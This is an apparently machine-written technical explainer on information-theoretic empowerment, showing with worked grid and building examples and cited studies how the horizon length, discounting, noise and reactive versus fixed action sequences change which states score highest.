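# How the Choice of Time Horizon Changes What Empowerment Rewards

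## What empowerment measures and where the time horizon enters

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence the states it later observes. The agent can be anything that acts and senses, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as a way to compare situations when an agent has no particular task. Roughly, the more the agent could do from a situation, the better the situation is. Calculating empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to count. This number is the measurement horizon, and changing it can change which of two situations scores higher.

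In an invented building, a robot stands between two doorways and, once inside, goes through a new door at every step if it can. One doorway leads to a lobby with eight doors, each opening on a cupboard that locks the robot in. The other leads to a corridor with only two doors, but each opens on a hall with ten further rooms. One move after arriving, the robot could be in any of eight places from the lobby but only two from the corridor. After two moves, the lobby still gives eight places and the corridor gives twenty. Working from the same correct floor plan, a designer who counts one move ahead will send the robot to the lobby, and a designer who counts two will send it to the corridor.

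The choice of time horizon matters more when an AI agent is empowering someone else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes earlier proposals to give AI agents the explicit task of empowering a human user, with empowerment as the key metric. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the appeal is that such a helper should open up as many future states as possible for the person without having to infer what the person wants. But without an estimate of the person's goals, the helper can't check its choices against them, so the number of steps its designers picked partly determines which options it favors, as a goal otherwise would.

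### From entropy to n-step empowerment

The definition of empowerment uses three quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about an outcome before it is observed. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a random pick among eight equally likely doors has three bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If a switch controls a lamp, knowing the switch's position removes all uncertainty about whether the lamp is on, but if the wire is broken, the mutual information is zero. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce. Engineers use it as the limit on how fast a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

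Klyubin and colleagues treat acting as a kind of transmission. The agent's actions are the signal sent, the world is the channel, and the agent's own later sensor reading is the signal received. They prefer capacity to plain mutual information because mutual information is symmetric between its two variables and so doesn't show which one causes the other. Capacity presupposes a sender with complete control of the input.

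For an agent that starts in state s and takes n actions, the n-step empowerment is

E_n(s) = max over p(a_1 … a_n) of I(A_1 … A_n ; S_n | s)

Here A_1 … A_n are the n actions, S_n is the state the agent observes after the last action, and p(a_1 … a_n) is a probability distribution over whole action sequences. The horizon n sets both the length of the sequences and when the agent observes the state. The states in between matter only because they affect which final state the agent reaches.

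In a deterministic world the formula collapses into a count. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so someone who knows the sequence has no remaining uncertainty about the final state, and the mutual information equals H(S_n), the entropy of the final state alone. Entropy over k possible outcomes is largest when all k are equally likely, and it then equals log2 k. The agent can always bring that about: it picks one sequence for each final state it can reach and gives them equal probability. Hence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, derive it,

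E_n(s) = log2 (number of distinguishable states the agent can be in after n steps)

Those states form the reachable set, and doubling its size adds one bit of empowerment. In the building above, the lobby's empowerment is 3 bits at a horizon of either one or two steps, while the corridor's rises from 1 bit at one step to about 4.32 bits at two.

A smaller invented world illustrates the maximisation. It has three states, X, Y and Z, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is. "Go" moves it from X to Y or from Y to Z, and does nothing at Z.

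| Start state | Reachable set at n = 1 | E_1 | Reachable set at n = 2 | E_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X, Y | 1 bit | X, Y, Z | 1.58 bits |
| Y | Y, Z | 1 bit | Y, Z | 1 bit |
| Z | Z | 0 bits | Z | 0 bits |

An agent starting at X has four possible two-step sequences. Stay-stay ends at X, stay-go and go-stay both end at Y, and go-go ends at Z. If the agent picks among the four with equal probability, it lands on Y half the time, and the entropy of its final state is 1.5 bits. If it instead gives stay-stay a probability of one third, go-go one third, and splits the remaining third between the two sequences that end at Y, the three end states are equally likely and the entropy rises to log2 3, about 1.58 bits, which is the maximum. X has higher empowerment than Y at two steps, although they tie at one step.

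The count covers only states that the agent can tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment on an infinite open grid where an agent can move in four directions or stand still. The agent can reach 61 cells from any starting point, so empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that the agent can push. If the agent can sense the box, empowerment near it rises as high as 7.79 bits, because ending in the same cell with the box in a different place now counts as a different state. If the agent can't sense the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push it. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) later described empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism.

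Using only the final observation is a convention. *Empowerment*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, allows a whole sequence of sensor readings instead. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work differs in how it samples the future state, and some recent definitions choose the time of observation at random, with a discount factor that sets how far ahead it tends to be.

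In a noisy world, counting reachable states no longer measures empowerment, because one action sequence can end in several states and the outcomes of different sequences can overlap. Researchers then compute the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence equal probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose outcome distributions differ most from the average, until the capacity estimate stops changing.

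### Fixed and reactive action sequences

In the formula for E_n(s), the agent chooses all n actions at the start and carries them out regardless of what happens. Such a fixed sequence is called open-loop. A reactive, or closed-loop, agent can adapt each later action to what it has observed so far. In a deterministic world, the two give the same count, because an agent that knows its starting state and the rules can predict every observation it will make. With noise, the counts can differ. Salge and colleagues reported that most calculations up to 2013 used fixed sequences, and they guessed that reactive ones would change the results little in most scenarios but take much more computation.

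That guess fails badly in at least one world. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid in which a narrow corridor opens onto a square laid out like a chessboard. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other colour only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a far corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves also fail at random, so an agent that acts without looking soon loses track of which colour it is standing on. The paper reports exact empowerment for fixed sequences of one to six actions. Inside the square this empowerment falls as the horizon lengthens, so an agent that maximises it stays in the corridor. For a reactive agent, which can check the colour before each move, the paper argues that empowerment grows with the square of the number of steps, so such an agent prefers the middle of the square.

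They concede that the trap might seem contrived, but argue that someone who crossed a city by a plan fixed in advance would almost certainly be hit by a car. Their milder test has no traps, only random pushes after each step. In a four-room grid, 25 cells on a side, agents with fixed sequences of 25 actions could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states, compared with 45.9 for reactive agents. The gap is large, though some of it may come from how well each kind of agent learned, since these are estimates from trained agents.

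The usual definition of the reactive version comes from Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with directed information. Directed information sums, over all steps, how much the actions so far affect the next observation, given the agent's earlier observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts this as the more general starting point. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig do the same for a human whom a robot assists. They point out that the reactive value can never be lower than the fixed one, because a reactive agent can always ignore its observations.

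### Potential and effective empowerment

E_n(s) describes what an agent could do from s, even if it never does it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment. They distinguish it from effective empowerment, the influence on future states that an agent has under the policy (a rule for choosing actions) it actually follows. In the three-state world, an agent at X with two steps ahead of it has a potential empowerment of 1.58 bits, whatever its policy. Its effective empowerment is 1.5 bits if it picks among the four sequences at random, and zero if it always stays put.

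Their example is a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment, the ability to exert control, climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. One who seeks effective empowerment, which requires actually exerting control, sets off down the trails, taking a different one for each choice. An agent rewarded only for potential empowerment therefore has no reason to use the options it has gathered.

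For a helper, the distinction determines whose behaviour goes into the score. Potential empowerment assumes a person who makes the best possible use of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that this ideal actor is only a device for scoring a state, not a prediction of what the human will do. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure leaves out bounded rationality, the limits on how well real people find and carry out good actions. Effective empowerment instead requires a model of the particular person. It is also easier to compute, which is why *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adopts it. In that paper, the assistant learns to write text that the person would predictably have written anyway, since typing it would have given them little influence over the result. For both measures, someone must still specify how far ahead the later state lies.

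### Local, universal, task-independent

Klyubin and colleagues reasoned that death is too rare and comes too late for an animal to learn from it which situations to seek, so they supposed that animals have some more immediate guide. This could be sugar concentration for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person, and in each case having more of it makes more actions possible. Empowerment was their attempt to measure all three on one scale, and they summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

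Salge and colleagues list three properties the measure should have. It is local, so an agent can compute it from knowledge of the dynamics around it, without a map of the whole world. It is universal, so the same formula covers any body, sensors and environment describable with probabilities. It is also task-independent, because it includes no goal or external reward.

The horizon affects the first and third of these. Locality depends on n. An agent with a five-step horizon needs to know the world only five steps out, and even a complete change at the sixth step would not affect its score. A longer horizon would capture that change, but the agent would need to know more of the world.

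Task-independence has a drawback even at a fixed horizon. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that maximises empowerment prefers an interface with enormous influence over details irrelevant to every goal the person might have, and passes over one that would let the person attain any of those goals. The horizon adds a further difficulty, which Salge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They make an exception to task-independence for "minor niche-dependent parameters", and elsewhere write that users of the measure still face several choices that can affect the result, including the step count. Whether the step count is minor depends on the world. Going from one step to two only breaks a tie in the three-state example, but it changes which location ranks highest in the building with the lobby and the corridor. Whether any setting could be neutral between values is a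 further question. Klyubin and colleagues gave a hint about which setting to use in their original argument for the measure, where they wrote of situations in which "in the long term one could do many different things", but they did not say how long that is.

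## How the ranking of states changes as the horizon grows

Each starting state s has an empowerment value E_n(s) at a horizon of n steps, and plotting these values against n gives a curve for that state. A ranking reversal occurs when two curves cross, so that the state with more empowerment at shorter horizons has less at longer ones. Curves can cross because one climbs faster than the other or because one falls. At long horizons many curves also merge, and empowerment then no longer ranks those states.

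### The ceiling on every curve

An agent with |A| actions has |A|^n different sequences of n actions, so its choice of a sequence can carry at most n log2 |A| bits. Its final observation can carry at most log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of states it can tell apart. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, and therefore

E_n(s) ≤ min(n log2 |A|, log2 |S|)

Actions and observations both limit empowerment, but only the limit from actions rises with each step added to the horizon. For an agent with five actions in a world of 100 cells, the actions allow 2.32 bits per step and the observations allow 6.64 bits in total, so the observations set the lower limit once the horizon reaches three steps.

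Most curves stay well below this ceiling. *Impoverished Empowerment*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, gives two reasons, noise and redundancy. Redundancy means that several action sequences lead to the same place. In the paper's grid world, the agent has to move north, south, east or west at every step. It has 64 sequences of three moves, but on open ground these end in only 16 cells, since north then west leads to the same cell as west then north. Its three-step empowerment is therefore 4 bits, while the ceiling is 6. Walls and doorways make redundancy vary from place to place, so the curves of different states have different shapes.

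At very short horizons, the limited number of actions can hide real differences between states. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can move in four directions or stand still. At a horizon of one step, its empowerment is the same in a locked room with walls one step away as in an open field. If the room is three cells by three, then at two steps the agent can reach 9 cells in the room, or 3.17 bits of empowerment, and 13 in the field, or 3.70 bits. Longer horizons increase its empowerment only in the field.

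### When one curve climbs faster

In a constructed example, an agent can always stay where it is. It starts either at a hub surrounded by eight rooms, each with a single door back to the hub, or at the root of an endless tree of one-way passages, where every junction has two passages leading onward.

| Horizon n | States reachable from the hub | E_n at the hub | States reachable from the root | E_n at the root |
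|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| 3 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 15 | 3.91 bits |
| 4 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 31 | 4.95 bits |

From the hub, the agent can reach any of the eight rooms in one step or stay where it is, which makes nine possible states. Further steps add nothing because the rooms are dead ends. From the root, the agent can end n steps at any junction up to n levels down, since it can walk to a nearby junction and wait there. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1 such junctions, so the root's empowerment rises by about one bit per step. The hub ranks higher at one and two steps, and the root ranks higher from three steps on.

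Whether the curves cross depends on states beyond the shorter horizon. If the tree ended two levels down, only seven states would ever be reachable from the root, and the hub would stay ahead at every horizon. Yet at n = 2 the root has the same score whether the tree ends after two levels or continues forever. Salge and colleagues mention a longer horizon as a possible solution, but it would also leave out any states beyond its last step.

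The ranking can flip more than once. Suppose one of the hub's eight rooms has a hatch into a tunnel. The tunnel takes up three steps, the next step leads to a warehouse floor, and a thousand storerooms open off that floor. The number of states reachable from the hub now rises from 9 at one step to 13 at five, then to 1,013 at six. From the root of the endless tree, the number is 63 at five steps, 127 at six, 511 at eight and 1,023 at nine. So the hub leads at one and two steps, the tree from three to five, the hub again from six to eight, and the tree from nine onward. A designer therefore can't conclude that the ranking has settled just because it is the same at three, four and five steps.

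### Why only the state at step n counts

The agent observes only the state after exactly n steps, so the reachable set leaves out any state it only passes through on the way. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that this setup is convenient because researchers can treat a whole action sequence as a single atomic action.

If the agent can stay put, it can walk to any nearby state and wait there until step n, so the states it can reach after exactly n steps are the same as those it can reach within n steps. Being able to stay also means that n-step empowerment, E_n, never falls as the horizon grows. Adding "stay" to the end of every n-step sequence gives a set of (n+1)-step sequences with the same outcomes, so E_(n+1) is at least as large as E_n. This argument also holds in a noisy world, as long as staying leaves the state unchanged.

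Removing the option to stay changes how the hub and the root of the tree rank, even though the map of the building is the same. An agent at the original hub must enter one of the eight rooms at the first step and return at the second. It could be in eight places after one step, one after two, and eight again after three, so its empowerment alternates between 3 bits and 0. An agent at the root must move down one level at each step. It could be at any of 2, 4, 8 or 16 junctions after one, two, three or four steps, which gives it 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits. The hub leads at one step, the root leads at two, they tie at three, and the root leads at every longer horizon.

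The grid of Anthony and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Their agent can't stand still, so after two moves it could be in any of 9 cells, which don't include the four next to its starting point. If it could also stand still, it could end up in those four too, for a total of 13.

### When options disappear

Curves can also cross because one of them falls. In another constructed example, an agent at the top of eight water slides must take one immediately. It spends the first two steps on the slide, and at the third step it lands in a pool that all eight slides share and that it can't leave. A second agent stands between two doors and must go through one, which locks behind it for good. The first agent could be in any of eight places after one or two steps, which gives 3 bits, but only in the pool after three, which gives 0 bits. The second agent has 1 bit at every horizon.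 The top of the slides therefore ranks above the spot between the doors at horizons of one and two steps, and below it at longer horizons.

Going by this example, a long horizon removes options that make no lasting difference, though this also depends on whether the agent can wait. Suppose both agents can stay at their starting points for as long as they like, and the agent at the slides can tell the upper half of a slide from the lower half.

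| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, no waiting | 8 states, 3 bits | 8 states, 3 bits | 1 state, 0 bits |
| Doors, no waiting | 2 states, 1 bit | 2 states, 1 bit | 2 states, 1 bit |
| Slides, waiting possible | 9 states, 3.17 bits | 17 states, 4.09 bits | 18 states, 4.17 bits |
| Doors, waiting possible | 3 states, 1.58 bits | 3 states, 1.58 bits | 3 states, 1.58 bits |

If the agent can wait, then three steps after starting at the slides it could be at the top, in the upper or lower half of any slide, or in the pool. That makes 18 possible states, and the number stays at 18 at every longer horizon. The slides therefore rank above the doors at all of these horizons, even though every slide ends in the same pool. A long horizon lowers the value of short-lived options only if the agent has to use them right away.

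In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) work through a noisy world with three states and two actions that shows a reversal in the ranking of states as the horizon grows. They give empowerment as an effective number of outcomes, so 2 corresponds to 1 bit and 1 to 0 bits.

| Start state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
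| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State 2 ranks first at one step, because its two actions always have different outcomes, while the outcomes of the two actions in state 1 overlap. From two steps on, state 1 ranks first, though its lead shrinks from 0.17 to 0.02 by the fifth step. The agent can't leave state 3, so empowerment there is zero at every horizon. Jung and colleagues use the table to show why the definition takes a maximum over action probabilities, and don't remark on the change in ranking.

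If the agent in the example picks all sequences with equal probability, the effective number of outcomes for state 2 drops from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because many of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap. Taking the maximum keeps the value at 2 by giving no probability to sequences that duplicate one another's outcomes. Without the maximum, a longer horizon would lower a state's score just because many sequences from it end in a trap, even if the agent could easily avoid all of them.

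### What is left at very long horizons

In a deterministic world with finitely many states, where the agent can always stay put, each state's curve eventually levels off. If R(s) is the set of all states the agent can reach from s in any number of steps, then E_n(s) = log2 |R(s)| once n is large enough for the agent to reach every state in R(s).

If the agent can get from every state to every other, R(s) eventually includes every state as the horizon grows, and all states tie at log2 |S|. This is called saturation, and it sets in by the time n equals the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. In the hub with its eight rooms, that distance is two steps. At a horizon of one step, the hub has 3.17 bits and each room has 1 bit, because from a room the agent can only stay or return to the hub. At two steps, the agent can get from any room to any other, so each room also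 has 3.17 bits.

If some moves are irreversible, the states don't all tie. Suppose the agent moves from s to t. Every state it can reach from t was also reachable from s, through t, so R(t) is never larger than R(s). If there is a way back, the two sets are identical and the move doesn't change long-run empowerment. If there isn't, R(t) lacks at least s, and the move permanently lowers long-run empowerment. The loss depends on what share of the reachable states the move cuts off. If the agent can reach 100 states, losing one lowers its empowerment by about 0.014 bits and losing half lowers it by 1 bit. Using up part of a stock that never refills is an irreversible move.

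Long-run empowerment does not, however, depend on how long a state takes to reach. A room one step away and a room a thousand steps away each count as one state, provided that the horizon is at least a thousand steps. No move can raise long-run empowerment, because the value of the agent's present state already includes everything it could do later. An agent that maximised this quantity would avoid irreversible moves but would otherwise have no preference, even between moving and standing still forever.

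Ji and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent can pick up a key at the top of a hallway and also set it down there. The agent needs the key to enter part of the grid. They measure empowerment with a discount factor, and the agent that maximises it fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room. If moves always succeed, the derivation above implies that with a fixed and very long horizon, having the key and not having it would give the agent the same empowerment, because it can always go back for the key.

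If the agent has to move at every step, the empowerment curves may never settle. The hub then has 3 bits at odd horizons and 0 at even ones. Each of the eight rooms has 0 bits at odd horizons and 3 at even ones, because an agent that starts in a room must be in the hub after one step and can be in any room after two. The ranking of hub and room therefore reverses each time the horizon grows by one step.

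### What noise does to the differences

Noise can remove the differences in empowerment between states even in worlds with irreversible moves. This happens if, for every action sequence, the probabilities of the possible final states end up the same wherever the agent started. Every starting state then gives the agent the same channel, and so the same capacity.

The differences between states' empowerment curves can shrink quickly as the horizon grows. In a walled grid where a gust of wind has a 5 percent chance at each step of carrying the agent to a random cell, the starting cell affects the outcome only if no gust has come yet. The probability that no gust has come is 60 percent after 10 steps, about 8 percent after 50 and 0.6 percent after 100, and the differences between the curves shrink towards zero along with it.

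The value that all the curves approach can be above zero. In the windy grid, the agent can use its last steps to press against the east or west wall, and its final position will usually show which it chose. The noise erases the influence of the starting cell but not of these last steps. Long-horizon empowerment would still not help an agent choose between cells, because it is nearly the same for all of them.

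Ji and colleagues offer a geometric way to picture this, which replaces the counting of states when outcomes are uncertain. They prove that potential empowerment equals a kind of radius:

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q)

P(s) is the set of all probability distributions over future states that the agent can bring about from s. D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q. The formula gives the radius of P(s), which is the divergence from the most central q to the distribution in P(s) furthest from it. The proof covers reactive agents and a discounted future, but information theorists have long known the same identity for channels in general, so it also applies to E_n(s). If noise makes all the outcomes of an agent's choices look alike, the set shrinks and the radius approaches zero. If noise only makes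 the sets for two starting states coincide, their radii become equal.

Noise can also make a single curve fall, because an agent that noise keeps moving can't reliably stay where it is. In the chessboard world of Gregor and colleagues, the curve falls when the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions, but not when it can react along the way. Whether two curves cross in a noisy world can therefore depend on which kind of agent the measure assumes.

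### The Tragedy of the Greek Gods

The empowerment values of all the states in a world form its empowerment landscape, and an empowerment-maximising agent moves towards states with higher values. After saturation the landscape is flat, meaning that all states have the same value. Salge and colleagues describe this for a ten-by-ten maze, where five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. At 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any of the 100 cells, so every cell would have an empowerment of log2 100, or 6.64 bits. The value would be the same at 1,000 steps. They call such a landscape meaningless because it no longer distinguishes states by the options they offer.

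They then describe a parallel effect that comes from the sensors. If the agent could sense its position and every action it had taken so far, each action sequence would lead to a different observation, no matter where the agent started or how many walls stood in its way. Empowerment in every state would then equal the logarithm of the number of sequences, which is 232 bits for 100 steps with five actions. Every state reaches the ceiling formula's limit on observations when the horizon is too long for the size of the world, and its limit on actions when the sensors are too rich.

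Salge and colleagues call both effects the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In their comparison, all-knowing and all-powerful agents find no structure in the world that matters to them, and the gods of the Trojan War had to work through human fighters with limited knowledge and power to take part in anything meaningful. Salge and colleagues infer that an empowerment landscape needs limits on acting and sensing to be useful, but they leave the choice of limits to later research.

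The problem with sensors comes up in ordinary simulations. Jung and colleagues note that in a continuous world without noise, different actions will usually lead to slightly different positions, so with exact sensing, empowerment would have its maximum value everywhere. They avoid this by adding a small amount of random noise, which they interpret as limited resolution in the agent's actions or sensors. A little noise can therefore be necessary for empowerment to differ between states, even though a lot of noise can remove those differences.

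More recent work shows both limits. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, computed empowerment maps of a grid world at several horizons, and the 32-step map is mostly uniform. They call this a fundamental limitation of the n-step measure at large horizons and propose a discounted sum over many horizons instead. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) tests a method that replaces action sequences with K learned skills, which are ways of behaving that the agent can choose as a whole. A choice among K skills can carry at most log K of information. The estimates equal that value almost everywhere, so the map is flat because of the limit on what the agent can choose.

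With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach any cell from any other, so the equal scores are correct. They are useless for guidance because the measure doesn't reward getting somewhere sooner. They would still reveal a pit that the agent couldn't climb out of, since the pit would score 0 bits, well below every other cell. The cell next to the pit would score as high as the cell furthest from it, because in a deterministic maze the agent never falls in by accident.

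In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, who also introduced impoverished empowerment, write that if n is too small, the options that distinguish two states may lie beyond the horizon, and that if n is too large for the size of the world, all states can appear equal. They also doubt that any single n would suit a whole world, since different parts of it may need different horizons. For example, in a building with a few small closets and a large warehouse, empowerment will saturate in every closet long before the horizon is long enough to tell the parts of the warehouse apart.

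Their remedy is a soft horizon. The agent considers all sequences of n actions, as before, then looks at which states it could reach in m more steps after each one. If the sets of states reachable after two sequences overlap a great deal, the sequences count as variants of one strategy. Within each strategy, the agent prefers the sequence from which it expects the most empowerment later on. This addresses a weakness of the plain count, which values all final states equally. At a horizon of one step, a dead-end room and the entrance to an endless tree each add one state to the reachable set, but a soft horizon would distinguish them. The method requires choosing both n and m instead of a single horizon.

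### The cost of a long horizon

Even where a long horizon would give a useful ranking, researchers often can't compute it. With |A| actions there are |A|^n sequences of length n, so each additional step multiplies the number by |A|. Many planning methods calculate a state's value from the values of its neighbours. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) says that empowerment doesn't allow this shortcut, and the paper's exact calculation starts afresh for each state. The paper concludes that n has a practical upper limit.

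In the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences at five steps and about 9.8 million at ten, so doubling the horizon from five to ten makes each round of the calculation take about ten million times as much computation. Their experiments typically use three or five steps. A horizon chosen to fit the available computing power can still determine the ranking. For example, someone with only enough computing power for two steps would rank the hub above the tree.

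In deterministic worlds, an agent can avoid much of this computation. In their second paper, Anthony and colleagues lengthen the action sequences one step at a time and, after each step, keep only one sequence for each state reached. The discarded sequences would add nothing, because how the agent reached a state doesn't affect what it can do next. The computation then grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. On an open grid with four moves, over a billion 15-step sequences end in only 256 cells. The method helps much less in the endless tree, where the number of states also doubles with every step.

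Impoverished empowerment, from their first paper, also discards sequences that lead to different states. It starts with an ordinary calculation over a few steps, usually fewer than six. A method called the information bottleneck then sorts the sequences into a fixed number of groups with similar outcomes, and the agent keeps one representative from each group. From the final state of each representative, the agent explores the next few steps in full, reduces the results to the same fixed number, and repeats this until the sequences are long enough.

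In the paper's example, the agent builds sequences of 15 moves in three stages of five and keeps 16 sequences after each stage. It examines 4^5 = 1,024 sequences in the first stage. In each of the other two, it examines 1,024 continuations of each of the 16 kept sequences, or 16,384. The total is 33,792, compared with about 1.07 billion for a full search. The final 16 sequences include those that go straight in each of the four compass directions.

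Which sequences the agent keeps depends on how many it may keep. In a three-step test with 16 possible final states, an agent that could keep 16 sequences kept one for each state and lost no empowerment. An agent that could keep only 12 dropped the four final states that the most sequences led to. When Anthony and colleagues allowed only four out of 4,096 six-step sequences, each one kept led to a state that no other sequence reached. The "most useful" sequences here are therefore the hardest to replace, which a person wouldn't always call useful.

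Without noise, the surviving sequences may also end close together, since neighbouring cells count as different states just as distant ones do. When Anthony and colleagues gave each action a 5 percent chance of being random, the surviving sequences spread out into different parts of the building, because the noise made sequences with nearby endpoints easy to confuse.

These savings make it possible to explore far ahead, but they don't give a ranking of states at long horizons. Anthony and colleagues say they gave up computing how desirable a state is and used the method to find desirable patterns of action instead. If someone used 16 surviving sequences to score states, no score could exceed 4 bits, and all states with at least 16 distinct futures would tie. Early selection could also hide a reversal in the ranking. In the hub with the hatch, an agent that kept only four of the nine one-step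 options might discard the room with the hatch, since after one step it looks no different from the other seven rooms. The agent would then never count the thousand storerooms behind the hatch.

Later methods mostly learn their estimates from experience. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) stacks learned skills in layers to make long-term empowerment easier to compute. *Scaling Empowered Agents* also uses learned skills, and warns that an approximate search for the best skills gives only a lower bound on empowerment. If the estimates fall short by different amounts in different states, they can rank the states wrongly. For example, an algorithm that finds most of the skills near the hub but misses many deep in the tree may still rank the hub first at a horizon where the true curves have already crossed.

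## Discounting, and the measure's horizon against the planner's

A fixed horizon ignores everything after step n and counts all the states within reach equally. A discount factor γ makes this cutoff gradual. The agent observes its state at a random time t, which has probability (1 − γ)γ^t for t = 0, 1, 2, … Equivalently, before each step the agent continues with probability γ and otherwise stops and observes its state. The average look-ahead is γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is 1 step at γ = 0.5, 19 steps at 0.95 and 99 steps at 0.99.

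Observation times vary widely around these averages. At γ = 0.95, the most likely time is t = 0, before the agent has acted, with a probability of 5 percent. About half of all observations come by step 13, and 36 percent come at step 20 or later, beyond the reach of a fixed horizon of 19 steps.

### One observation at a random time

Ji and colleagues build this random time into the definition of potential empowerment:

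E(s) = max I(Z ; S_+ | s)

S_+ is the state at the random time. Z is a skill, a reactive way of behaving that the agent picks at the start and follows until the observation. The maximum is over the available skills and the probabilities of picking them. This definition differs from E_n(s) in using reactive skills instead of fixed action sequences and a random time instead of step n.

Because the observation comes at a random time, discounted empowerment depends on how soon the agent's choice takes effect. In one of their proofs, an agent enters one of K rooms on its first step and never leaves. Its n-step empowerment is log2 K at every horizon, but its discounted empowerment is γ log2 K, because with probability 1 − γ the observation comes before the agent has moved and reveals nothing about its choice. If the rooms lay at the end of a shared corridor, so that the agent entered its room only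 at step d, the same reasoning would give γ^d log2 K. With eight rooms and γ = 0.95, that is 2.85 bits when the rooms are one step away, 1.80 bits at ten steps and 0.23 bits at fifty. A fixed horizon of fifty steps would give 3 bits in all three cases.

Ji and colleagues also prove that discounted empowerment equals an expected time saving, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the agent with eight rooms makes repeated runs, each ending at a random observation time. To end a run in a particular room, it needs 8/γ runs on average if it picks a room at random each time, and 1/γ if it commits to that room. Commitment therefore makes the search eight times shorter, a saving of 3 bits. Commitment saves nothing for the share 1 − γ of runs that end at the starting point, so the average saving is 3γ bits, the same value as before.

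### Adding up many horizons

The "discounted empowerment" of Schneider and colleagues is a different quantity. They compute ordinary n-step empowerment at every horizon and add up the results, with less weight on the longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E_1(s) + λE_2(s) + λ²E_3(s) + …

The sum stops at the end of an episode (one run of the task), and the discount factor λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Each term is a separate channel capacity with its own best choice of action sequences. Ji and colleagues' definition has only one capacity, so a single set of skills has to serve every possible observation time, and the observed state doesn't reveal that time.

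The sum can distinguish states that have equal empowerment at a long fixed horizon, because saturated terms cancel when two states are compared. If the agent can wait, the hub has 2.17 bits more empowerment than each of its eight rooms at one step and the same amount from two steps on. The later terms add equally to both, so the hub keeps its 2.17-bit lead in the sum for any λ.

Schneider and colleagues tested the measure as preparation for tasks an agent doesn't yet know. The agent lived in a deterministic grid world and could move in four directions or wait. It first learned to seek states with high empowerment, then to reach a particular goal cell. The researchers repeated the second stage for every possible goal, totaling 835 runs with each of the simpler learning algorithms. They mapped empowerment at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and for the discounted sum.

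In the comparison of horizons, which used the basic REINFORCE algorithm, agents with this preparation needed less data to learn their goals than agents without it. The benefit shrank as the fixed horizon got shorter, and performance also fell when the horizon was too long. The discounted sum did well without a tuned horizon. Performance was sensitive to n but largely insensitive to λ, so Schneider and colleagues fixed λ at 0.95 and concluded that discounted empowerment was the most effective choice.

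This evidence comes from one small, noiseless grid. The prepared agents in the noisy grid used a fixed horizon of five steps, so that experiment doesn't test the discounted sum. The advantage of preparation also depended on the learning algorithm, with no clear improvement under PPO, a more advanced one. λ could have hardly mattered because saturated terms cancel. In a small grid where an agent can get anywhere, only the first few horizons separate the states, and a larger λ mostly adds the same amount to every state's total. That explanation wouldn't apply to a world where some places keep opening up new options for hundreds of steps.

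### Discounting moves the reversal

With discounting, the ranking of the hub and the endless tree still depends on a parameter, now the discount factor γ. With a fixed horizon, the hub ranks first at one and two steps and the tree from three steps on. One way to discount is to weight each E_n by (1 − γ)γ^(n−1) for n ≥ 1 and add up the results. The weights sum to one, so the total is an average over horizons. The hub's average is 3.17 bits at every discount factor. The tree's average is 2.73 bits at γ = 0.5 and 4.15 bits at γ = 0.7, and it overtakes the hub's at about γ = 0.58.

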